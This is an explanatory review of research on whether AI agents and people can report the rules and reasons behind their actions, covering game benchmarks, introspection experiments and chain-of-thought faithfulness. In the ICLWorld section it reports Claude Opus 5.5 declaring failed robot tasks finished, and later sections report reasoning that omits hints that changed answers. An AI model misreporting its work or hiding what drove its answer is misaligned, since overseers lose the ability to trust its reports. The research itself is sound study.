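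Gemini-3.1-Flash is the clearest exception to guessing, and the study's best candidate for a model that used knowledge it did not report. It scored 0.60 on the task with an overriding role. Each version of this task has two test guardians, one with the overriding role and one without. An agent that had learned only the usual rule would get one guardian right at once and have to guess for the other, with an expected score of 0.57. Gemini may therefore have used half the rule. Stating that half should have earned partial credit, but its descriptions earned none in any of the 20 versions.

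Even so, asking a model to describe a rule in its own words is a demanding test. Zheng and colleagues also asked two models directly which weapon or procedure a particular guardian required. GPT-5.4-mini got about 79% of the weapon questions right, although its rule descriptions for those tasks earned only 37% of the marks. Similarly, people who couldn't state the grammar behind letter strings could say which letters might come next. The request for a rule was also about the accounts rather than the model's own play, so it tested whether the model could work out the rule, not whether it could report what had guided its choices.

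Players also sometimes scored higher for describing a rule than for efficiency, so an efficiency score can understate what an agent knows. On a task where class sets the extra step and role sets its position, GPT-OSS-120B earned 42% of the marks for describing the rule but had an efficiency score of 0.03. All seven people correctly described the rule with an overriding role, but they averaged 0.78 for efficiency, partly because they mistyped names or went to the wrong place.

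### A level cleared on a false theory

AutumnBench scores only what agents do, but a model's written reasoning can show what it believed when it succeeded. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models playing games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle environments. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal.

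Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions. Its reasoning shows that it wrongly thought clicking teleported the active character, but the level was forgiving enough for this theory to work. The second level required it to match shapes and push them. Opus adapted its theory to "click each target to fill it" and never recovered.

This is different from having knowledge that one can't report. If someone had asked Opus about the rule after the first level, it would probably have described the teleporting click. That answer would have been wrong about the game but right about what was guiding its moves, since it played the next level with the same mistaken belief. The first premise fails here, as it did for KataGo, because an agent could clear the first level without knowing what a click did.

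In another game, Opus understood by its fourth step that movement was mirrored, and it cleared the first level. On the second level, it discovered that the mirror's axis could move, but then began inventing rules about punching holes. It had described the right mechanism without settling on it, so one correct sentence in an agent's reasoning is weak evidence of what it will do next.

These are individual cases, and ARC Prize does not report how many levels the models won with a false theory of the game. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the agents' findings. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so its replays came from a separate run designed to make it describe its thinking. Both models' official scores were low, at 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

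The test setup probably made the models look worse at learning than they were. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A model that sees its past moves but not the reasons for them is less likely to notice that an early theory was wrong.

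Scores have since risen sharply. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning. In the second setup, at its highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its notes, written in a compact shorthand, record where things are, how they interact and which actions to take in what order.

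When Astra could also run code, it wrote programs that modelled each game. For a maze with moving guards, one program predicted the patrols and another checked the predictions against what happened. An agent that chooses its moves by running such a program has written down at least some of the information it acts on, in a form people can read and test. A program used this way is much better evidence of a link between action and report than a plausible explanation written after a win.

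ARC Prize does not report how often Astra still clears a level while relying on a false theory. Astra clears nearly every level, so it can't often hold a false theory that makes it fail the next one. The scores would not reveal a false belief that never makes it fail a level.

### Knowing the rule and still failing

In *ICLWorld*, agents often identified a rule but failed to carry it out. Each task has three alternative rules for reaching its goal, and the agent learns one of them from a text or a video. For example, it may have to rewrite customers' notifications with the first letter in lower case and the rest in capitals. After the agent studies the rule and before it acts, the researchers ask it a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate branch of its context. The agent therefore starts the question and the task with the same information, and answering can't affect how it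 performs the task.

After watching video demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra answered 98.0% of the questions about robot tasks correctly but completed only 19.6% of those tasks. For computer tasks, it answered 97.3% of the questions correctly and completed 57.7% of the tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash answered every question about the robot tasks correctly and completed 5.9% of the tasks.

In one task that Astra failed, it had to load four coloured blocks into a box in a certain order. It identified the order correctly and started with the right block, but the block didn't settle into its place. Astra tried repeatedly to grasp it again, then gave up and reported that it couldn't correct the block's position. Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave up in 44% of its failed runs and declared the task finished in the other 56%. An agent can therefore know the rule and still misreport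 whether it has followed it.

This question suits the task because the agent has to state the rule just before using it, and the task is nearly impossible without the rule. When three models received only the goal, they completed at most 8.1% of computer tasks and no robot tasks. But the researchers had stated or demonstrated the rule to the agent, so a correct answer shows that it understood the lesson, not that it could report something it had learned by succeeding.

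The rarity of success after a wrong answer is also less informative than it sounds, because the figure of at most 6% is a share of all runs, including those where the agent answered correctly. Astra's percentages imply about four wrong answers in 162 runs, so at most 2.5% of its runs could have combined a wrong answer with success. Testing whether agents can succeed without being able to identify the rule would require many more wrong answers.

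Some agents in *ICLWorld* succeeded by copying. On 13 computer tasks, the video showed the whole task. The four weaker models completed 84.6% of these tasks when the situation was exactly the one in the video, but 46.2% when the situation changed and the rule stayed the same. With written rules, the success rate was nearly the same in both situations. Like the managers in the sugar factory who repeated stored responses, these models seem to have learned what to do in one case but much less about why.

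### How much a written rule helps

A win is better evidence that an agent has learned the rule if agents often lose only because they don't know it, though knowing the rule doesn't guarantee a win. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 games, each displayed as a short string of text. Players have to discover both the rules and the aim. One game has a rule that lilies grow only on the graves of roses.

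Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the games without a description of the rules, and Opus 5, a stronger model, won 50. When the researchers gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no advice on strategy, it won 69. It also almost stopped using the sandbox that many games provide for experiments. In the one game it still lost, it cleared seven of eight levels, compared with two without the description. Gemini could evidently play nearly all the games once it knew how they worked.

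Not every model benefits this much. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which the agent draws a path across a grid under hidden rules. It compared a card stating the rules with a text of the same length that gave only general advice, and both explained the controls. The scores below measure efficiency relative to people over the first five levels of eight games.

| Model | No extra text | General advice | Rule card |
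|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

Opus 5 solved every level when it had the card. Qwen3.8-27B scored about one point higher with the card than with general advice, less than the normal variation between its runs. A loss is weak evidence about whether such a model knows the rule, because it usually loses even when given the rule.

Writing a rule down can also improve a model's play. In one experiment in HERO'S JOURNEY, Zheng and colleagues had models propose a rule, check it against the accounts and revise it before playing. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 0.42 to 0.87 on a task where class sets the weapon's size and role sets its colour, but brought no reliable improvement on the tasks with extra steps. In Berry and Broadbent's study, instruction similarly improved participants' control of the sugar factory only when they thought aloud.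 Putting a rule into words can apparently help an agent learn to use it.

Neither rule-card experiment shows that an agent must know the rule to win. The description was enough for Gemini to improve and win most games, but it had already won 18 without one and may have won some of those with partial or false theories. Battleday and colleagues asked human players, and some of the agents, to write down how each game worked after they finished. Comparing those accounts with the true rules, separately for games won and lost, would directly test the link between winning and reporting.

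### Notes for the next player

Liu's study of handovers, which graded agents' notes fact by fact, comes closer to such a test. The artificial worlds have 323 facts in total, such as what the goal is, what ends a life and in what order things must happen. A separate model reads only the agent's note and answers a multiple-choice question about each fact, so a note can earn credit for stating only some of the rules. One of the options for each question is "the note does not say".

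In the basic version, eight agents each play one life and leave a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For comparison, a single agent plays all eight lives and remembers everything. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent reached the goal in 74% of the last four lives, compared with 57% for the chain. In their notes, the agents in the chain correctly stated 30% of the facts after the first life and 50% by the fifth, with no improvement after that.

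The notes preserved what earlier agents had learned fairly well. A fact recorded correctly in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes was also correct in the next note 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Some rules take several lives to work out, so an agent with one life and a short note may never see enough evidence.

Liu tested this explanation by changing what the agents and the note writers could see. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's results on the ten worlds where the chain had fallen furthest behind the single agent. Progress runs from 0 to 5, where 5 means reaching the goal.

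| What each new agent receives | Average progress |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note based on the record of every life so far | 3.47 |
| The record itself | 4.29 |

Both kinds of note had the same 300-character limit, so the improvement from 1.65 to 3.47 came from what the writer could see. Asking the writer for a list of confirmed, rejected and open ideas did not help. Again, the writer probably hadn't yet worked out many of the missing facts.

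The remaining difference, between 3.47 and 4.29, is more relevant to whether agents can report what they use. An agent plays better with the full record than its successor does with a note drawn from it, so something in the record that helps agents play doesn't get into the notes. Allowing the writer 1,500 characters produced no improvement, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference.

The agent may still be able to report that knowledge. An agent with the full record can consult it when a situation comes up, whereas a writer has to anticipate what the next player will need. Liu graded the notes but did not ask the agents with the full record the questions about facts. If those agents answered most of the questions correctly, they could report the information when asked, and it would be missing only from the free description.

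Models that learn more do not necessarily pass on a larger share of what they learn. GPT-5.6 Luna gained more from remembering its earlier lives than GPT-6 Luna did, but it lost 48% of that gain in the chain, while GPT-6 Luna lost 30%. Ranking agents by how well they play would therefore be a poor guide to how much their notes preserve.

### Artificial grammars for language models

Researchers have also given language models the kinds of tests that psychologists designed for people. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) ran three artificial-language experiments on gpt-4o and o3-mini, two OpenAI models now far behind the most capable ones. After each experiment, they asked each model what it had learned.

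In the first, the models read short stories containing nine invented nouns. Some nouns took the regular plural ending *-ka*, and each of the others had its own. The models then supplied plurals for new nouns. When five of the nine nouns were regular, o3-mini used *-ka* 75.6% of the time and named it as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs. When only three were regular, it used *-ka* 56.7% of the time and named it in 7 runs, and it used the ending more in the runs where it recognised it.

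With five regular nouns, gpt-4o used *-ka* for 41.7% of new nouns, about twice the 20% expected from choosing among the five endings at random. Yet it never correctly identified *-ka* as the regular ending. In some runs it listed both *-ka* and *-po* as regular, which Ma and Xu recorded as a failure although the answer was partly right. Partial credit for such answers would have reduced the measured gap between gpt-4o's use of the endings and its ability to report the rule.

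The second experiment used sentences made of two phrases, each with a marker word followed by a content word. Each marker went with only some content words, so "alt deech" was correct but "alt hift" was not. The models read 24 correct sentences and then judged new lists of correct and incorrect ones.

In this experiment o3-mini rejected nearly every sentence. When asked why, the reason it often gave was that it had accepted only sentences that matched one of the examples. This apparently describes its judgements well, although it is a poor description of the grammar. Despite its low score at judging sentences, o3-mini could correct almost all the incorrect ones by referring to the examples.

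The results for gpt-4o are harder to dismiss. It accepted about 60% of the correct sentences and none of the incorrect ones, including those whose only fault was a marker with the wrong content word, so its judgements depended on which words belonged together. But afterwards it could not say which markers went with which content words, and it failed to repair sentences with the wrong pairings. Ma and Xu showed it the faulty sentences when they asked for repairs, so it did not fail only at recalling a rule unprompted.

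The model may still have relied on something simpler than the pairings, such as whether a phrase or sentence looked familiar. It would then reject the wrong pairings without having learned which content words form a group. Asking whether "alt hift" had appeared in the examples would test for that simpler knowledge.

In their third experiment, Ma and Xu used the two grammars for letter strings from the study by Alamia and colleagues, whose participants could not report the rules. Each model judged 120 strings and was told after each one whether its answer was right. Both models became more accurate, and both did better on the grammar that people had also found easier.

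The models then answered seven questions that the human participants had also received, such as which letters are likely to come first and which to follow "XT". People and models both did better on the questions about the easier grammar. These questions test what a learner might use much more directly than a request for the rules does, and the answers suggest that people who reported no rules had learned something they could report. But Ma and Xu compared average scores for the two grammars and did not check whether a model's answers would have produced its own judgements. Perruchet and Pacteau did make this kind of check with students, by simulating sorting from what each one recognised.

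Even a perfect match would leave some doubt about where a language model's answers come from. A person answering the questionnaire has to rely on memory, but a model that still has the 120 strings in its context can search them for the letters that follow "XT". It could answer correctly even if its earlier judgements had depended on something else. To test whether the answers and judgements share a source, a researcher could change the internal activity that drives the judgements, as others did with Othello-GPT's representation of the board, and see whether the answers change in the same way.

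## Explaining one's own choices

An explanation such as "I pressed A because A opens the study on green" contains a claim about the world and a claim about why the agent acted. The table agent with the printed card was right about the hall but wrong about why it acted.

Checking a claim about why an agent acted requires changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the choice changes. Even a correct explanation may not show that the agent has access to its reasons, because some reasons are easy to guess.

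### Stockings and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

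Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with others in their culture, rather than by remembering how they made it. For example, a stocking's weave seems a more plausible reason to prefer it than its place on a table. On this account, people explain their choices correctly when the real cause happens to be plausible.

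Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with women who read a long application file for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant on four qualities, then said how the factors had influenced each rating. A factor's true influence was the difference between average ratings with and without it. Separate observers, who saw no file, guessed how each factor would influence such ratings.

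| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with true influence | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were right about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than a guess by an observer given a general description of the situation.

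Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that this position couldn't be falsified, that it defined causes so that people could not have access to them, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalyzed the job-applicant study, they found clear evidence that readers did have access to their mental processes. The design seems unfair to the readers, because each saw only one version of the file and so could not observe the difference between groups that was counted as the "true influence". Each correlation also seems to rest on five points, one per factor. With so few points, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91.

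A person can also be right to leave a real influence out of an explanation. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, with "Tide" as the expected answer. Across eight cues of this kind, memorizing the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the pairs without prompting. But about half of those who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it anyway, so "My mother uses Tide" may have been the correct explanation for them. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that participants may often have been right to name something else as the more important cause.

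*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that studies like the stocking study ask about the causes of a mental process, whereas introspection concerns the process itself. A shopper might be fully aware of comparing the stockings without knowing what made one pair seem better. That is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what would have changed the shopper's mind.

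People do much better at reporting how much they care about the features of what they are choosing. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between rental homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each one. The researchers also estimated these weights from the choices. The correlation between each person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

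Morris and colleagues also applied a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. Observers saw every choice a person had made and earned money for describing that person's weights accurately. The observers' correlations were still lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people seem to know something about their own choices that others can't infer from watching them. However, the researchers had told the choosers beforehand to pay attention to how they chose. They also didn't test influences like position on a table, so people may still be as unaware of those as Nisbett and Wilson thought.

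### How Claude added 36 and 59

For a language model, researchers can compare an explanation with the computation itself. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released by Anthropic in 2024, adds two-digit numbers. Given 36 + 59, it works along two paths at once:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
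- The other path finds the last digit. It looks up what happens when a number ending in 6 meets a number ending in 9, and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the model's answer. No step in this account carries a 1. In the method taught at school, carrying the 1 makes the answer 95 instead of 85, while here the estimate of size rules out 85.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. This is a correct way to do the sum, but it is not how the model did it. They traced the computation of 95 again in this conversation, in case the model had switched methods, and found the same two paths.

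"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes the mismatch between how the model adds and how it says it adds to the way it acquired the two abilities. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced right answers, and no text describes the resulting method. The model's explanation resembles those Nisbett and Wilson attributed to people, since anyone who went to school could have given it without observing the model.

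The model also uses this lookup to complete academic citations, where it has to work out the year from a journal's volume number. When the researchers replaced the lookup for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which supports the view that the lookup supplies the last digit.

This is a single example, and the tracing method works on a simplified substitute for the model. Lindsey and colleagues say it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The question was also slightly ambiguous, since a person asked "how did you get that?" might reasonably describe how to do such a sum. But someone who took the answer literally would have been wrong about how the model got its result.

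### Reporting a preference learned from examples

Researchers who train a preference into a model without describing it know what a correct self-report would be. They can do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models could then report the new tendency with significant accuracy, although the question contained no hint of it.

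Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models could report something more detailed. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between apartments that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. Each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher score,

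score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where each x says how much of an attribute the option has, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that Macbeth's weights are 60 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and that the other attributes are equal. An apartment with the highest ceiling and the largest floor scores 60 − 40 = 20. One with a middling ceiling and the smallest floor scores 30, so Macbeth prefers it.

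The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. They used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked each model, in separate conversations, to imagine being the character and say how heavily it was weighing each attribute. In a second stage, they fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows how closely the reported weights matched the weights behind the choices.

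| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

These results are hard to explain as good guesses because the weights were random. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the first row shows that common sense was almost useless. Practice also improved reports about characters the models had never trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. That result is less impressive because common sense probably shaped the choices for those characters and could have shaped the reports too.

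Plunkett and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models introspected. Learning the choices might also have taught the models to give the right reports, without those reports depending on whatever produces the choices. It is also debatable whether the reports are about the model. The training examples described what Macbeth would choose, so the model may have learned a fact about Macbeth and used it both to choose and to report.

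Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with models whose internal activity they could examine. They trained Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. Early in a separate training run with the largest model, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in that run, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

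Learners in the sugar factory task also started giving accurate reports late, but they might have learned what to report by watching themselves succeed. Qwen3 couldn't have done this when questioned, because it made its choices and its reports in separate conversations.

Atkinson and colleagues then compared the parts of the network that matter for choosing with those that matter for reporting. They added a small set of extra weights to each of the early and late versions of the model and trained those weights on the choices of one new character, repeating this for 32 characters. They then scored how much each part of the added weights contributed to each task. The average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means the same pattern. The 38th of 64 layers contributed most to reporting in both groups. It also contributed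 most to choosing in the accurate models, but in the inaccurate models the 49th layer did.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's description of its preferences can have the same source as its choices. But all the accurate models came from the late version and all the inaccurate ones from the early version, so some other effect of longer training might explain both the similarity and the accuracy.

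### Predicting oneself

Felix Binder and colleagues tested self-knowledge in a different way in 2024. They fine-tuned models to predict their own responses to prompts without first giving them, and each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. The models thus pass a test like Nisbett and Wilson's, but this may be little evidence that they know the reasons for their responses. Plunkett and colleagues point out, as Binder's team had, that a model could work out its response internally and then describe some feature of it. A person could likewise predict that they will pick the right-most stockings without knowing why.

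*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines something closer to a model's reasons for its choices. Researchers trained models to predict facts about a model's internal workings, such as how the output changes when part of the input is removed or the internal activity is altered. Models trained to explain themselves did so better than other models trained to explain them, even when the other models were more capable.

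Training a model to report on itself can, however, make its reports more accurate without making them depend on what they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on correct self-reports taught a model to answer without using the internal signal it was supposed to report. Changing the signal during training, so that only reports that followed it were correct, fixed the problem.

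### Noticing an inserted concept

Researchers can also create the cause themselves. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to models' internal activity. He told the models that such a "thought" might be present and asked whether they noticed one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he inserted it at the best layer and strength. They did so before the concept had affected their text in a way that could have revealed it, so they weren't just reading their own output.

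It is unclear what the models detected. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model's state was also unusual on every trial with an inserted concept, so a model could have answered correctly by detecting that something was odd, without detecting that its activity had been altered. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without altering its internal activity. Four open-weight models (models anyone can download and examine) often reported these as insertions too, even when told to distinguish the two. If a model reports an insertion whenever its state is unusual, that state still causes the report, but the report doesn't identify what made the state unusual.

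Attempts to repeat the finding in open-weight models have had mixed results. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs that several models could detect concepts the researchers had inserted. With nine possible concepts, the best result carried 1.66 bits of information about which one had been inserted, about half the 3.17 bits needed to identify it every time. Results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Giving the models a document about introspection helped some of them but lowered accuracy in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75.2% to 37.9%.

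*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that eight open-weight models did no better than guessing at distinguishing a real change to their internal activity from a sham one. Linear probes could identify the change from the same activity, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0% where guessing would give 50%. A model fine-tuned to report such changes succeeded almost perfectly, which shows that the test could detect the ability. For the other eight, the third premise of the four-step argument fails because the information is in the network but doesn't reach the answers.

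One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was a partial exception to this failure. Its answers were at chance, but its confidence differed somewhat between real and sham trials, scoring 0.647 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A weak signal in an answer's confidence or probability might help explain why some studies find detection and others don't.

### Reasoning written before the answer

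Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, this reasoning can help the model reach the answer. Researchers can test whether it does by altering the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted a mistake. If the answer stays the same after someone corrupts a step, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

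Another method is to ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that favours one option, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

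Newer measurements are higher but vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study by Young that put faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9% across twelve open-weight models. In that study, a model's training predicted its score better than its size did. Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable because they depend on the model and the task. An earlier comparison described in *Lie to Me* found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than similar models not trained to reason, but it used only hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user.

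Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites evidence that rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10–14 percentage points while accuracy held steady. It also cites studies in which models settled on an answer before writing their reasoning, and in which changing a step no longer affected the answer once the reasoning was 70–85% complete. The last part of the reasoning may then justify a decision the model has already made.

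Plunkett and colleagues note that tests like these measure what a model mentions unprompted, while their own measures what it can report when asked. A model that leaves out a hint might still correctly answer "Did the hint affect your choice?" It would then have access to the cause but have failed to mention it, which is easier to fix than a lack of access. But the question suggests its own answer, so the researcher would also have to ask the same question about hints that had no effect. When asked, about a third of Nisbett and Wilson's students agreed that the word pairs had influenced them, yet for some words many more students reported an influence than the pairs could have affected.

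### Which explanations follow their causes

The strongest evidence for accurate self-reports comes from a large model describing preferences that researchers trained into it. The preferences are random, so neither the model nor an outsider can guess them, and the parts of the network that produce the choices overlap with those that produce the reports. Some models can also report changes that researchers make to their internal activity, especially after training for that task. Models without that training do this unreliably and may detect only that something is unusual.

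There is much weaker evidence that models can accurately explain how they reached a particular answer. In the addition example, the model's explanation of its method was wrong, and written reasoning often leaves out a hint that changed the answer. People seem to be similar. They can report how much they value a home's features but may not notice that the home's position in a list affected their choice.

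A coding agent's explanation of why it chose one fix over another may not show that it knows why. A plausible reason is nearly always available, and another programmer could have supplied it by reading the code. If the agent says it rejected a library because the library was out of date, the developer can test this by restoring the original files, substituting a current version and running the task several times. If the agent still rejects the library as often as before, the library's age probably wasn't the reason.

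## How training links acting to reporting

Whether an agent can report what it knows depends partly on how it became skilled. It can learn from rewards for its actions, or by imitating people who explain what they do. It can also work out the rules during a single session from a record in its context, or reason in words before each action. Most language-model agents combine several of these methods, and each method links acting to reporting differently.

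### Rewards for actions alone

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's reward doesn't depend on anything it says about its environment. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. For one attempt, training reduces a quantity that is roughly

−(A₁ log π(a₁ | h₁) + A₂ log π(a₂ | h₂) + …)

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the policy chooses action a after history h. A is positive if the attempt went better than usual and negative if it went worse. The environment's response to each action becomes part of the next history, so the agent can use it, but the training objective doesn't include predicting it.

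Very few researchers seem to have measured directly whether such training changes an agent's ability to predict its environment. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did so with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model was given a history and an action and asked which of eight observations would come next. The wrong options were the results of other actions in the same situation. Figures are percentages, and guessing would give 12.5% in the last column.

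| Training | Tasks completed | Next observation identified |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 4.1 | 28 |
| Task reward | 70.0 | 22 |
| Task reward and practice at prediction | 77.9 | 42 |

Training on task reward alone turned a model that nearly always failed into one that usually succeeded, but its predictions did not improve. It got about 15 fewer questions right out of 256, a drop that could be chance. The model also gave slightly less probability to the text that came next, so the result isn't just a loss of skill at multiple-choice questions. This is clear evidence that performance can improve without an improvement in what the model can report, though it comes from one small model in one environment.

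Training with rewards can also make an agent less versatile. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained four small models on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Every model became more likely to succeed on a single try but less likely to succeed at least once in eight tries. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the single-try rate rose from 17.2% to 22.1%, while the eight-try rate fell from 49.2% to 30.7%. In Sokoban, the eight-try rate clearly fell for only one of the four models.

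Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to a weak grasp of the game's states and dynamics. When they first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to describe the current state and predict the next one, it scored 70.9% and 75.0% on FrozenLake after reward training. Describing the state without the prediction training gave 27.6% and 34.8%. In Sokoban, however, better state descriptions produced most of the gain, so an agent's difficulty may lie in reading the board rather than predicting the effect of a move.

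### Imitating experts who give reasons

An agent trained by imitation learns actions and explanations together, because both appear in the text it copies. Training rewards resemblance to that text, whether or not the explanation fits how the agent itself acts. Claude's claim to have carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 probably arose this way. A copied explanation can still be true of the environment. The agent is then like the table agent that has a card of rules but doesn't use it.

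There is little evidence on whether training an agent to copy written reasons changes how it acts. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares models trained on an expert's actions alone with models trained on the same actions plus written reflections on why those actions were better than the alternatives. Success rates were 82.5% without reflections and 83.3% with them in ALFWorld, and 43.7% and 45.0% in a set of customer-service tasks. These differences were no larger than the variation between runs. A stronger language model wrote the reflections afterwards, so they weren't the expert's own reasons. The paper doesn't test whether the reflections made the models better at explaining their actions.

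### Practice at predicting results

Every step of a task shows the agent what its action led to, so Lu and colleagues could train prediction without collecting new data. They added a term to the training that penalises the network for giving low probability to the text that the environment returned. The weight on this term is

λ = 1 − (average reward / maximum reward)

An agent that averages 7 points out of 10 on a task therefore has a λ of 0.3, and prediction counts most on tasks where the agent is failing.

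This practice raised ALFWorld success from 70.0% to 77.9%. When the researchers shuffled the data so that actions were paired with the wrong results, success was only 72.2%, so most of the gain depended on learning what the actions do. The method doesn't ask the agent for forecasts during the tasks, so the improvement must come from changes that practice made to the network.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* trained a model to predict the results of its actions in a separate stage, before any reward for completing tasks. The model reasoned about an action and then described the result it predicted. It earned a reward if a separate network scored the description as close enough in meaning to what happened. The table shows the percentage of tasks that models completed after different kinds of training.

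| Training | Household tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for well-formed answers only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Copying the exact text of results | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Reward for predicting the meaning of results | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Reward for predicting meaning, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

The second row shows that the models didn't improve just by seeing more of the environment or by formatting their output better. Predictions improved much more than actions did. Human judges, who did not know which model had written each prediction, accepted 11% of household predictions before the training and 67% after it. For customer service, the figures were 13% and 61%. The researchers don't report the same test for models trained only on task reward, so these results don't show whether rewarding success alone would have improved the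 predictions.

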